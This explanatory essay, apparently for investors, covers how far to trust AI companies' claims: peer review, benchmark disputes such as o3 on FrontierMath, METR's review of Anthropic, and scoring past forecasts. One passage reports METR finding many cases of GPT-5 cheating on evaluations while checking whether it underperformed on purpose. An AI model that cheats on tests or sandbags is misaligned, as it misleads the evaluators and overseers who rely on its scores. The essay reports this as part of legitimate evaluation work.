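Janda and colleagues (2022) compared 547 clinical studies on medRxiv, a server for medical preprints, with the articles that journals later published. The results matched in 81% of cases and the interpretation in 96%. Brierley and colleagues (2022) found that, in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, conclusions in the abstract changed between preprint and journal version in 17.2% of papers about Covid-19 and 7.2% of other papers. Most of those changes did not alter the overall message. Carneiro and colleagues (2020) checked whether papers reported basic details of their methods, and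 found that journal versions included about 5 percentage points more of these details than preprints of the same work.

These figures suggest that a reader of a typical medical preprint loses little by not waiting for the journal version. But they cover only papers that journals eventually accepted. About a quarter of the medRxiv preprints from the month that Janda's group studied had not appeared in a journal two years later, and some of those may have been the worst. An unchanged paper may also contain an error that the referees missed, as the Chinchilla paper did.

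Applying the figures to AI companies would be risky. Medical researchers usually write a preprint knowing that referees will soon read it, so they have reason to include error bars and admit weaknesses from the start. A company that never intends to submit its launch report has no such reason. The R1 paper also seems to have changed more than most of these medical papers. Its main findings stayed the same, but it gained new tests, a safety section and a lot of information about how DeepSeek trained the model.

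### Conferences under strain

AI has made papers much quicker to write, and there are not enough reviewers to read them. ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026, almost four times as many as in 2023. ICLR received 55,972 for its 2027 conference, more than in all its earlier years combined, according to figures that Hiemstra (2026) shared on social media. If each ICLR submission had four reviewers who spent four hours on it, the reviews would take about 450 person-years of full-time work.

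Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) reports that researchers accused conference organisers of taking a "guillotine" to submissions, while ICLR blamed an influx of poorly written AI-generated papers and called some culling necessary. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to the same conference with unfinished or invented content. Five tables in one submission carried a note that all the values were "simulated placeholder results". Shah points out that such notes don't prove anyone meant to deceive, or that AI wrote them. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, reproduces a letter from a journal that rejected a paper unread because it didn't have enough reviewers.

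Reviewers have let through papers with invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyses 100 references to nonexistent works in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. One was to an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe". Between three and five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports such references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences over two years. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference. A false reference doesn't make an experiment wrong, and at NeurIPS the problem affected only about 1% of accepted papers. But anyone can look up a reference in a minute, so if reviewers don't do that, investors shouldn't assume that they have checked a curve fit.

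Checks of the science itself can be weak too. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw the experimenters had planted. At that rate, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one of four reviewers would catch it. Other flaws may be easier to see, so this is not a general detection rate.

AI models also write some of the reviews, though estimates vary widely. *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports that, for a sample of ICLR 2026 papers, one detector classed 24% of reviews as fully AI-generated and another classed 5%. The ICML 2026 organisers banned some reviewers from using AI and allowed others limited help, such as polishing their text, assigning the rules partly at random. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI anyway. The choice of rule made almost no difference to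 the share of papers accepted, which was 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the looser rule.

An AI review may not be worse than a human one. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared the two on 8,015 papers from ICLR 2026. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores put the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, and the AI scores about 71%. But people made the final decisions and may have trusted the human reviews more. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at another conference, AAAI, that produced an official AI review of every paper in less than a day. In 5,834 survey responses, participants preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on technical accuracy, among other things, although the AI sometimes misread equations and tables and had trouble telling major problems from minor ones.

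Authors can use the same technology before they submit. ICML offered them a checking tool from Google. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35.4% of survey respondents with theoretical results said the tool found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The respondents may have been the authors it helped most, but they had no reason to invent gaps in their own proofs. An AI check that finds real errors in an afternoon could be more useful to an investor than a human review that takes four months and skips the appendix.

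### The limit on preprints

Preprint servers are also receiving many more papers. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), the server's announcement, describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 40,363 papers in September, twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support requests. 闻 (2026), writing for a Chinese technology outlet, adds that submissions in arXiv's main AI category had grown more than sixfold and that a rejected paper still counts towards the limit.

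The limit has not yet reduced total submissions. They reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed a likely reason: the rule applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns. Avasthi (2026) objects to the limit in principle because it ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have.

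The limit makes little difference to what the largest AI companies can publish. One person would need 30 years to submit the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, but OpenAI has thousands of employees and its own website. Small groups, which often check the companies' claims, have neither. A two-person team that finds mistakes in three scaling charts in one month can still post all three papers, but a researcher working alone would have to wait to post the third.

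Since late 2025, the server has also required computer-science surveys and opinion papers to pass peer review elsewhere first, The Decoder reported. Authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper, such as invented references, now risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). These rules remove some of the worst papers, but they would still allow a well-written paper with a badly fitted curve.

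### Should investors wait for a review?

Some sceptics would treat everything an AI company says about its models as publicity until independent specialists have reviewed it, because the company chooses what to publish and gains from a good result. Referees can ask about what the company left out, and DeepSeek's answers to its referees show that such questions can bring out useful information.

Investors who believed only peer-reviewed results, though, would have judged the best-known cases badly. They would have accepted the Chinchilla interval, which was wrong, and Google's chip-design claims, which specialists still dispute. They would have ignored R1 for eight months, although anyone could download and test it on the first day. They would still be ignoring the GPT-4 report, which was never peer-reviewed, although its test scores gave a fair picture of a model that millions of people went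 on to use. Famous cases aren't a random sample, and reviewers have surely stopped many bad papers that nobody remembers. But companies submit so few reports for review that investors who waited for a review would usually never get one.

Peer review could get the numbers behind a scaling chart published, because referees are in a good position to demand them. This would be valuable even if the referees never looked at the numbers, since outsiders need them to check the chart. Defenders of the companies object that reviewers rarely rerun anything and that their verdict arrives after the model is obsolete. They are right about the rerunning, and the mistakes in both scaling papers came to light because outsiders did calculations or training runs that no referee had done.

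The argument that peer review is too slow holds for some claims but not others. DeepSeek released a successor to R1 in August 2025, a few weeks before *Nature* published the R1 paper, so the review came too late for anyone choosing a model to use. A scaling curve stays relevant for much longer, because companies use it to justify data centres and computing contracts that last for years. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, for example, runs through 2029. *Nature* took about five months to accept the R1 paper, and AAAI's experiment suggests that an AI reviewer could do a first check overnight. A company therefore has time to get its curve reviewed before asking investors to rely on it until the end of the decade.

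## Finding an independent test and judging its independence

Companies rarely submit their scaling curves for peer review, but outsiders test many of their other claims without being asked. These testers differ in how much access they have and in how free they are to publish results the company won't like.

### What each kind of check can catch

The checks at the top of the table are cheap. Those lower down need more money or more cooperation from the company.

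| Check | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the company's code | Bugs, and published figures that the code doesn't produce | A poor choice of method or data |
| Refitting the company's data | Wrong constants and overconfident error bars | Bad measurements, and training runs the company left out |
| Testing the released model | Scores that customers can't get | How the company built the model and what it cost |
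| Testing a model before release | Exaggerated or dangerous abilities, before anyone depends on the model | Changes the company makes after the test |
| Examining internal evidence | Private results that differ from the public account | Records the company doesn't show |
| Repeating the training | Results that depended on luck or on an undescribed detail | Which detail was responsible, if the company keeps its recipe secret |

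A check can't catch mistakes that the tester has inherited from the company. The refit of the Chinchilla law exposed a wrong confidence interval, but it relied on DeepMind's measurements, so it would have missed an error in them. Someone who tests a released model relies much less on the company. They can write new questions, which the model can't have memorised, and they use the same product that customers buy.

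Testing before release can give outsiders information that they couldn't get later. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR examine the model's reasoning, the working text that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", questions meant to show whether the test results could be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing badly on purpose and revealed many cases of cheating. A tester who saw only the final answers could have missed both.

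### Who pays, who knows the answers and who can block the result

A reader can judge how independent an outside check is by asking who paid for it, who chose the tasks, who had the answers beforehand and who could stop publication. Outsiders who rerun code, refit data or test a released model usually pay for the work themselves, choose their own methods and publish without asking permission. But the company still decides which code and data to release, and the answers to a public test may be in the model's training data.

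Anyone who tests a model before its release, or inside the company, depends on the company for access and can lose it even if they take no money. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and free use of their models. The organisations with enough money to repeat the training are mostly competitors, as DeepMind was when it corrected OpenAI's advice on model size. Competitors have a strong reason to look for mistakes, but they also have some reason to exaggerate them.

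A company that can veto outside reviews can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose outside evaluators write ten reviews of a company, four of them critical, and the company blocks two of the critical ones. The public then sees eight reviews, of which 25% are critical instead of 40%.

Anthropic had such a veto over a METR review of its August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions before publication. Their statement is good evidence about their own review, but it can't show how often companies block reviews, because readers never see the blocked ones.

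Readers are better off when the evaluator is allowed to say that the company has removed something. After METR published its GPT-5 report, Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that the public version left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions. Readers then knew what was missing, though they still had to trust METR about how much it mattered.

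### What happened with o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps private. A computer can mark the answers. On a livestream in December 2024, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said every model on the market scored below 2% on it. BusinessGhana quotes him as saying OpenAI's new o3 model could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of compute while working on its answers. OpenAI released o3 the following April. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI published the result of its own test on April 18, in which o3 scored about 10%.

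Both scores may have been accurate, because they came from different models. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI with coloured-grid puzzles, found that the December version of o3 solved 76% of them, or 88% with about 172 times as much compute. The version customers could buy in April solved 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI's December results for FrontierMath also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, as BusinessGhana points out, but the higher one appeared in the headlines.

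Epoch AI did not take part in OpenAI's test, so it could only suggest reasons for the gap. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three: OpenAI may have used more compute, a different selection of problems (180 instead of 290), or a more powerful scaffold. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it do things such as run code, check its work and try again.

Extra attempts alone can raise a score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the benchmark's hardest level, which then had 48 problems. The model solved six problems, or 13%, in each run, but only four in both. Counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded would give eight, or 17%. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them.

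OpenAI had also paid for the test. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was preparing to hold back. Epoch AI could publish any model's results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test.

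The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, who had also led the Chinchilla refit, admitted that Epoch AI should have "pushed harder" to be open about the partnership. For the December 2024 test, OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, held most of the answers and run the test itself. The April test was much more independent because Epoch AI ran it, using the model that customers were getting.

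Held-back problems make it possible to check whether access to the answers helped. A model trained on the solutions should do much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-back ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, which Epoch AI tested before the model's release.

| Level | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Problems Epoch AI held back |
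|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI considered neither difference statistically significant. With only 53 problems held back in the lower tiers, chance could easily produce a ten-point gap. In Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen. These results are reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but they can't show what happened with o3.

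An independent test can still contain errors. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) records that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the lower tiers and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12. The corrections affected more than 40% of the problems in the lower tiers. Anyone comparing an old score with a new one should therefore check which version of the test each score comes from.

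Newer models soon made the argument over 25% outdated. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, solving 40 of its 41 remaining problems, including the last one that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. Epoch AI had been right about the o3 that customers received in April 2025, but an investor who concluded from the 10% score that AI would stay weak at mathematics would have been badly wrong.

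Epoch AI has since tried a test whose answers nobody knew beforehand. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so no human judge is needed. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. The score measures what a model can do alone on that budget, so it is consistent with AI having solved open problems with more compute or human guidance.

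### Company scores beside outside scores

The o3 gap was much larger than usual. The next table compares the scores companies announced with scores from outside testers, including Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same set of tests on most major models. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of ARC Prize's grid puzzles.

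| Model | Test | Company's score | Outside score | Outside tester and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | Epoch AI; released model, 290 problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | GPQA Diamond | 86% | 84% | Artificial Analysis; no tools |
| GPT-5 (2025) | GPQA Diamond | 86% | 85% | Artificial Analysis; high reasoning setting, no tools |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 27% | Artificial Analysis; the same, without picture questions |
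| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Humanity's Last Exam | 44% | 45% | Artificial Analysis; no tools or picture questions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | 77% | 77% | ARC Prize; hidden puzzles |

On GPQA Diamond, a gap of two percentage points is only about four questions. Artificial Analysis leaves out the picture questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and that alone could explain why its scores were slightly higher than the companies'. In this small selection, company scores were close to the independent ones when customers could use the same model and the test was simple to run. The large gap arose when OpenAI reported results for an early version of a model, run with a private setup and a lot of compute.

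The two identical ARC-AGI-2 scores are one measurement, because Google published ARC Prize's result as its own figure. That is good practice, but a reader who counted it as two independent tests would be too confident. Agreement between separate tests can also mislead. If a model had trained on the GPQA questions, which are public, Google and Artificial Analysis would get the same inflated score.

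### What METR found at Anthropic

An outsider needs access inside a company to learn how fast its unreleased models are improving and why, because a benchmark can't show either. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR investigated this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on compute, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models.

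Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025, dating each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. The choice of date matters because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. A lasting acceleration fits better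 when the unreleased models are included.

The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not METR's choice of method. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR explained the lower figure by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

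Based on all its evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If progress had gone from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit.

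Press coverage left out much of this uncertainty. The summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) stated without qualification that Anthropic was developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year".

### What readers can infer despite the redactions

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, because a competitor could save a lot of money by knowing which methods had worked. But it would be equally plausible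 if the redacted evidence were weak, so readers can't use it to judge the evidence.

Every version of the benchmark analysis that METR published showed some acceleration, though the lowest figure, 1.1, is close to no acceleration. METR's overall judgment of about two is close to its benchmark estimate of 1.9, so METR can't have read the unpublished evidence as strongly contradicting that estimate.

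The 80% share for AI deserves less weight because METR's reasons for it were redacted, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the full report. She estimated how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves, using a simple model in which staff time and computing for experiments matter equally. In that model, finding improvements two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much staff work, the square of the overall speed-up.

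Cotra then raised her estimate to about 10 times, arguing that new ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two numbers are close, but this is weak support because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's number depends heavily on her assumptions.

METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August, which put the acceleration at less than double, was more definite than the private version, a difference that testing the released models could not have revealed. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's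 models in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Whether METR is independent enough

METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have examined how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and improving its models. METR disclosed all of this but had no power to finish the check.

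*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that financial auditors with ties like these would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

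Anthropic's independence rules for evaluators are looser than those for auditors. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were by then working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

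SE Gyges is right that METR can't act like a bank regulator, but METR has publicly criticised Anthropic more than once, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do. Reviewing an earlier risk report in May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected that a staff survey was too small and that its framing made the answers hard to interpret.

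Both organisations also had reasons to accept a high figure for the acceleration. METR exists to warn the public about rapid AI progress, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, although a high figure could also lead to costly precautions for Anthropic. An investor can reasonably treat METR's conclusion as much better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, but as weaker evidence than an analysis that outsiders can repeat.

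A financial audit is easier to rely on than an independent AI test because auditors work to settled standards. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody has comparable standards for judging whether AI could escape human control, so it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" companies' claims. Cotra wants the evidence published so that researchers can argue over it and develop better methods. This would also help investors, because two qualified evaluators could currently reach different figures from the same private data without either breaking a rule.

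### How often researchers can repeat a paper

Even published research can be hard to repeat. In 2019, the machine-learning researcher Edward Raff reported trying to rebuild the methods in 255 papers from 1984 to 2017, writing his own code instead of using the authors'. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%, counting a success when he could confirm at least three-quarters of a paper's claims.

Help from authors seemed to matter a great deal. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers he was having trouble with. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. Authors with sound results may have been more willing to answer, so the replies may not explain the whole difference. Raff chose papers that interested him, and some failures may have been his own, so his success rate isn't an estimate for the whole field. It also predates very large models.

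AI agents have since made part of this work much easier. In 2024, Princeton researchers introduced CORE-Bench, a test in which an agent receives a published paper's code and data and has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. The best agent initially completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 78% using the company's Claude Code software, and 95% after the researchers corrected grading errors. The same model had completed only 42% with older agent software. A tester who used the older software would have greatly underestimated the model. Epoch AI suggested weaker software as one possible explanation for the low score it measured for o3.

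Rebuilding a paper's experiments without the original code is much harder. OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, tested agents on this with 20 machine-learning papers, and the best agent earned 21% of the available marks. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning earned 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. Agents in late 2026 are far stronger. Their success rate on OpenAI's internal research tasks suggests they can do a good deal of this work, though those tasks were not attempts to repeat papers.

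Running a company's released code used to take a specialist days, but an AI agent can now often do it overnight. The effort of checking is thus a poor excuse for withholding the code behind a scaling chart shown to investors, although the company may still want to protect its secrets.

### Why almost nobody can repeat a frontier training run

Agents can't remove the need for chips. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, about 25 times as many as GPT-4, on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run takes about 350 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, repeating it would cost about $700 million and occupy 100,000 chips for nearly five months. The few organisations with that many chips would rather use them to train a better model of their own.

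Besides money, an outsider would need the training text and the recipe, and leading companies publish neither in full. Licences may prevent the company from sharing some of the text, and some may come from its earlier models. If an outsider used different text and got a different loss, the company could reply that the outsider hadn't followed its method. Google replied in much the same way when the San Diego group failed to match its chip-design results.

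Outsiders could still check much of a scaling curve without repeating its most expensive run. In the example above, a run with a hundredth of the compute would cost about $7 million, and one with a thousandth about $700,000. A university group with a grant or donated computing could afford the smaller run, and a government laboratory could afford both. The company would first have to publish the recipe for its smaller models and a sample of text on which to measure their loss.

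## How earlier claims and forecasts turned out

Few outsiders can repeat a company's training run, but anyone can compare the company's past forecasts with what happened. The share of similar claims that proved correct gives a starting probability, or base rate, for the next one. If 40 of 100 earlier forecasts came true, a reader should start at 40% and adjust for how the new one differs.

How much a reader should believe a forecast after seeing a good chart depends on how likely they thought the forecast was beforehand. Suppose a company is three times as likely to have such a chart if its forecast is right as if it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 3. A reader who gave the forecast a 40% chance (odds of 2 to 3) should then give it 67% (2 to 1), while a reader who started at 10% (1 to 9) should reach only 25% (1 to 3).

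Earlier claims help in judging a new one only if they are of the same kind. OpenAI's o3 score on FrontierMath, for example, helps readers judge the company's next benchmark announcement, but not its revenue forecasts.

### How to score a forecast

A grader should settle a forecast's exact wording, its deadline and the test that will decide it before looking at the outcome. Otherwise, a biased grader can choose a definition that gives the result they prefer. The grader should also choose which forecasts to score before knowing the results, so that failures people have forgotten count as much as well-known successes.

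A forecast that comes true after its deadline is still wrong, but investors need to know how it was wrong. A forecast is wrong about direction if the opposite happens, such as when progress speeds up despite a predicted slowdown. It is wrong about timing if the event happens too early or too late, and wrong about scope if the event happens for fewer companies, tasks or people than predicted. A company that always meets its forecasts a year late may still be a good investment if it has enough cash for the extra year.

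When forecasters give probabilities, a grader can do better than "hit" or "miss". *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on jobs, recommends proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, which for one forecast is

(p − o)^2

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes score worst. A forecaster who gave 90% to something that never happened scores 0.81, one who gave 60% scores 0.36, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Company leaders usually say "may" or "probably" instead of giving a number, so their forecasts can't be scored this way.

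### Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck

In April 2023, the news site TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck Anthropic was using to raise money. Anthropic planned to build a model called "Claude-Next" that would be ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the time, and expected to need a billion dollars over 18 months, according to the TechCrunch passage in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*.

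Nobody can check whether a model is "ten times as capable" without an agreed scale of AI ability. The original wording is also uncertain, because most readers have seen only reporters' paraphrases. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) uses the phrase "10 times more powerful".

Within the 18 months, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat the original GPT-4 on most published tests. Amodei later wrote that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but it suggests that overtaking GPT-4 took much less money than an investor would have guessed from the deck.

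The deck also put the training compute for the new model at about 10^25 operations, which TechCrunch described as several orders of magnitude more than the biggest existing models had used. GPT-4, released three weeks earlier, had probably used about twice as much as the new model would. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's figure secret, so an investor could easily have believed that the new model would use far more compute than any existing one.

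Anthropic's boldest forecast, which gave investors a reason to hurry, was that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those later cycles have hardly begun, so the forecast is still open, but the evidence so far is against it. Anthropic and OpenAI are still close rivals, and in 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were only months behind. A gap of months could still become permanent if AI speeds up its own development, but Anthropic didn't say how large a gap would count or how long it had to last.

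### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's forecast of March 2025 is much easier to score because it had a number and a deadline. He told the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote practically all of it. Because he said "may", almost no outcome could prove that second forecast wrong.

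He didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all code produced anywhere. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used a more charitable reading and tested the forecast on Anthropic alone. Figures since then use several definitions.

| Date | Share written by AI | Whose code, and how counted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 50% | Anthropic's, by lines merged into shared code (Redwood Research's estimate) |
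| January 2026 | About 20% to 40% | Most other businesses' |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic's, by lines merged |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Anthropic's, by "contributions" |

The January figures come from Fortune (2026), the May figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the September figure from the registration statement Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026. Amodei's statement was too broad as a forecast about all software. It was right in direction for Anthropic, but the change came up to a year later than he predicted.

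The delay could be shorter than a year, because Anthropic may have passed 90% before September 2026. The exact date is hard to determine because the definition changed. Anthropic explains that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, while the May figure covered only merged lines and missed some of Claude's work. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution". Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that outsiders had not verified several of its operating figures.

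Amodei judged his own forecast more generously. In October 2025 he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this held "on many teams", not uniformly. Redwood Research considered the first remark false and was more worried by his failure to correct it than by the forecast itself. In another interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That may be a fair description of a long trend, but with such a wide margin, a six-month forecast that came true a year late would count as a success.

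Critics can also change the test after a forecast is made. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of forecasts with verdicts, marks Amodei's forecast as false "in the relevant sense", on the grounds that lines of code are not a relevant measure. The verdict is right, but the reason is unfair, because Amodei forecast a share of code and people normally count code in lines. Whether that share matters to investors is a separate question. Redwood Research guessed that engineers with AI writing 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

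### Forecasts that came true, and one that moved

In August 2025, Anthropic told investors that its 2026 revenue could reach $26 billion, Fortune reported. The research company Sacra, citing the registration statement, puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. By that count, Anthropic had beaten its highest forecast by 28% with three months of the year left.

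OpenAI was also too cautious. In 2025 it wrote that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones from 2028. OpenAI didn't define "very small", but the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 was more than that. The first forecast came true, and the second may have come true two years early.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, used METR's time-horizon trend to predict in 2025 that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a margin of error that extended below eight. Anthropic quotes METR's later finding that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours. These estimates are for a 50% success rate, so the forecast was right if that rate counts as being able to do the work.

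Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk forecast a system "smarter than any human at anything" that year or, failing that, "next year for sure". By December 2026, AI had settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades, but nobody had shown a system that was better than people at everything. When a forecaster moves a deadline, the original forecast should still count as a miss, even if the new one comes true.

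### How the sceptics did

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. The title is in the present tense, so the models of the next year or two are a fair test of it. GPT-4 came out a year later and did far better than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam and many other tests, so Marcus was wrong about the direction of progress.

Parts of his argument have lasted better. He warned that scaling laws were observations that might not hold forever, and that language models made things up. He also argued that neural networks would need to be combined with software that follows explicit rules. Many of the best mathematical results of 2026 came from models working with Lean, a proof checker that follows such rules. But Lean had existed for years, and the results became possible because the neural networks improved.

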